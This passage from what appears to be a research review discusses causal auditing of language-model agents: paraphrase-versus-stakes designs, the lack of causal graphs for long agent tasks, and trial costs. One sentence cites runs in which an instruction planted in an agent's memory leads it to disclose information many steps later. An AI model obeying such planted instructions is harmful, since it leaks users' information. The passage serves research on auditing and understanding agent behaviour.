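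*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) crosses five paraphrases of each dilemma with five levels of stakes, using 10,500 trials per model. If rewording a dilemma changes the decision as much as raising the stakes does, the auditor shouldn't attribute the change seen at higher stakes to the stakes.

### Graphs for realistic, multi-step tasks

None of these studies recovers a causal graph over many variables for an agent doing a realistic task with many steps. The shopping task comes closest to being realistic, but the analysis relates a few features of two products to one final purchase. The programming agents read files, write code and run tests, but the experiment varies only the pressure and the auditor's note. *Biases in the Blind Spot* finds its own candidate variables and tests them in decision tasks, but it does not trace how one step of a longer run affects the next.

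Two other studies use causal structures for different purposes. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) presents long runs annotated with their causes, such as an instruction in the agent's memory that leads it to disclose information many steps later. It does not use a discovery algorithm to find these causes. *CAMO* (2026) automates causal discovery but applies it to simulated populations of language-model agents, to explain how individual behaviour produces group outcomes.

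Cost doesn't explain the gap, at least for short tasks. Ozer and Nti's 600 runs cost $14.23, or about 2.4 cents each. At that price, the 130,000 trials we estimated earlier for testing 20 inputs from random baselines would cost about $3,100. Defining the variables is harder than paying for the trials, because in a long task the agent's earlier actions determine much of what it sees later. A file that exists in one run may not exist in another. An auditor who changes an early message has to decide which later events count as the same variable across runs, and which can be held fixed without making the task incoherent.
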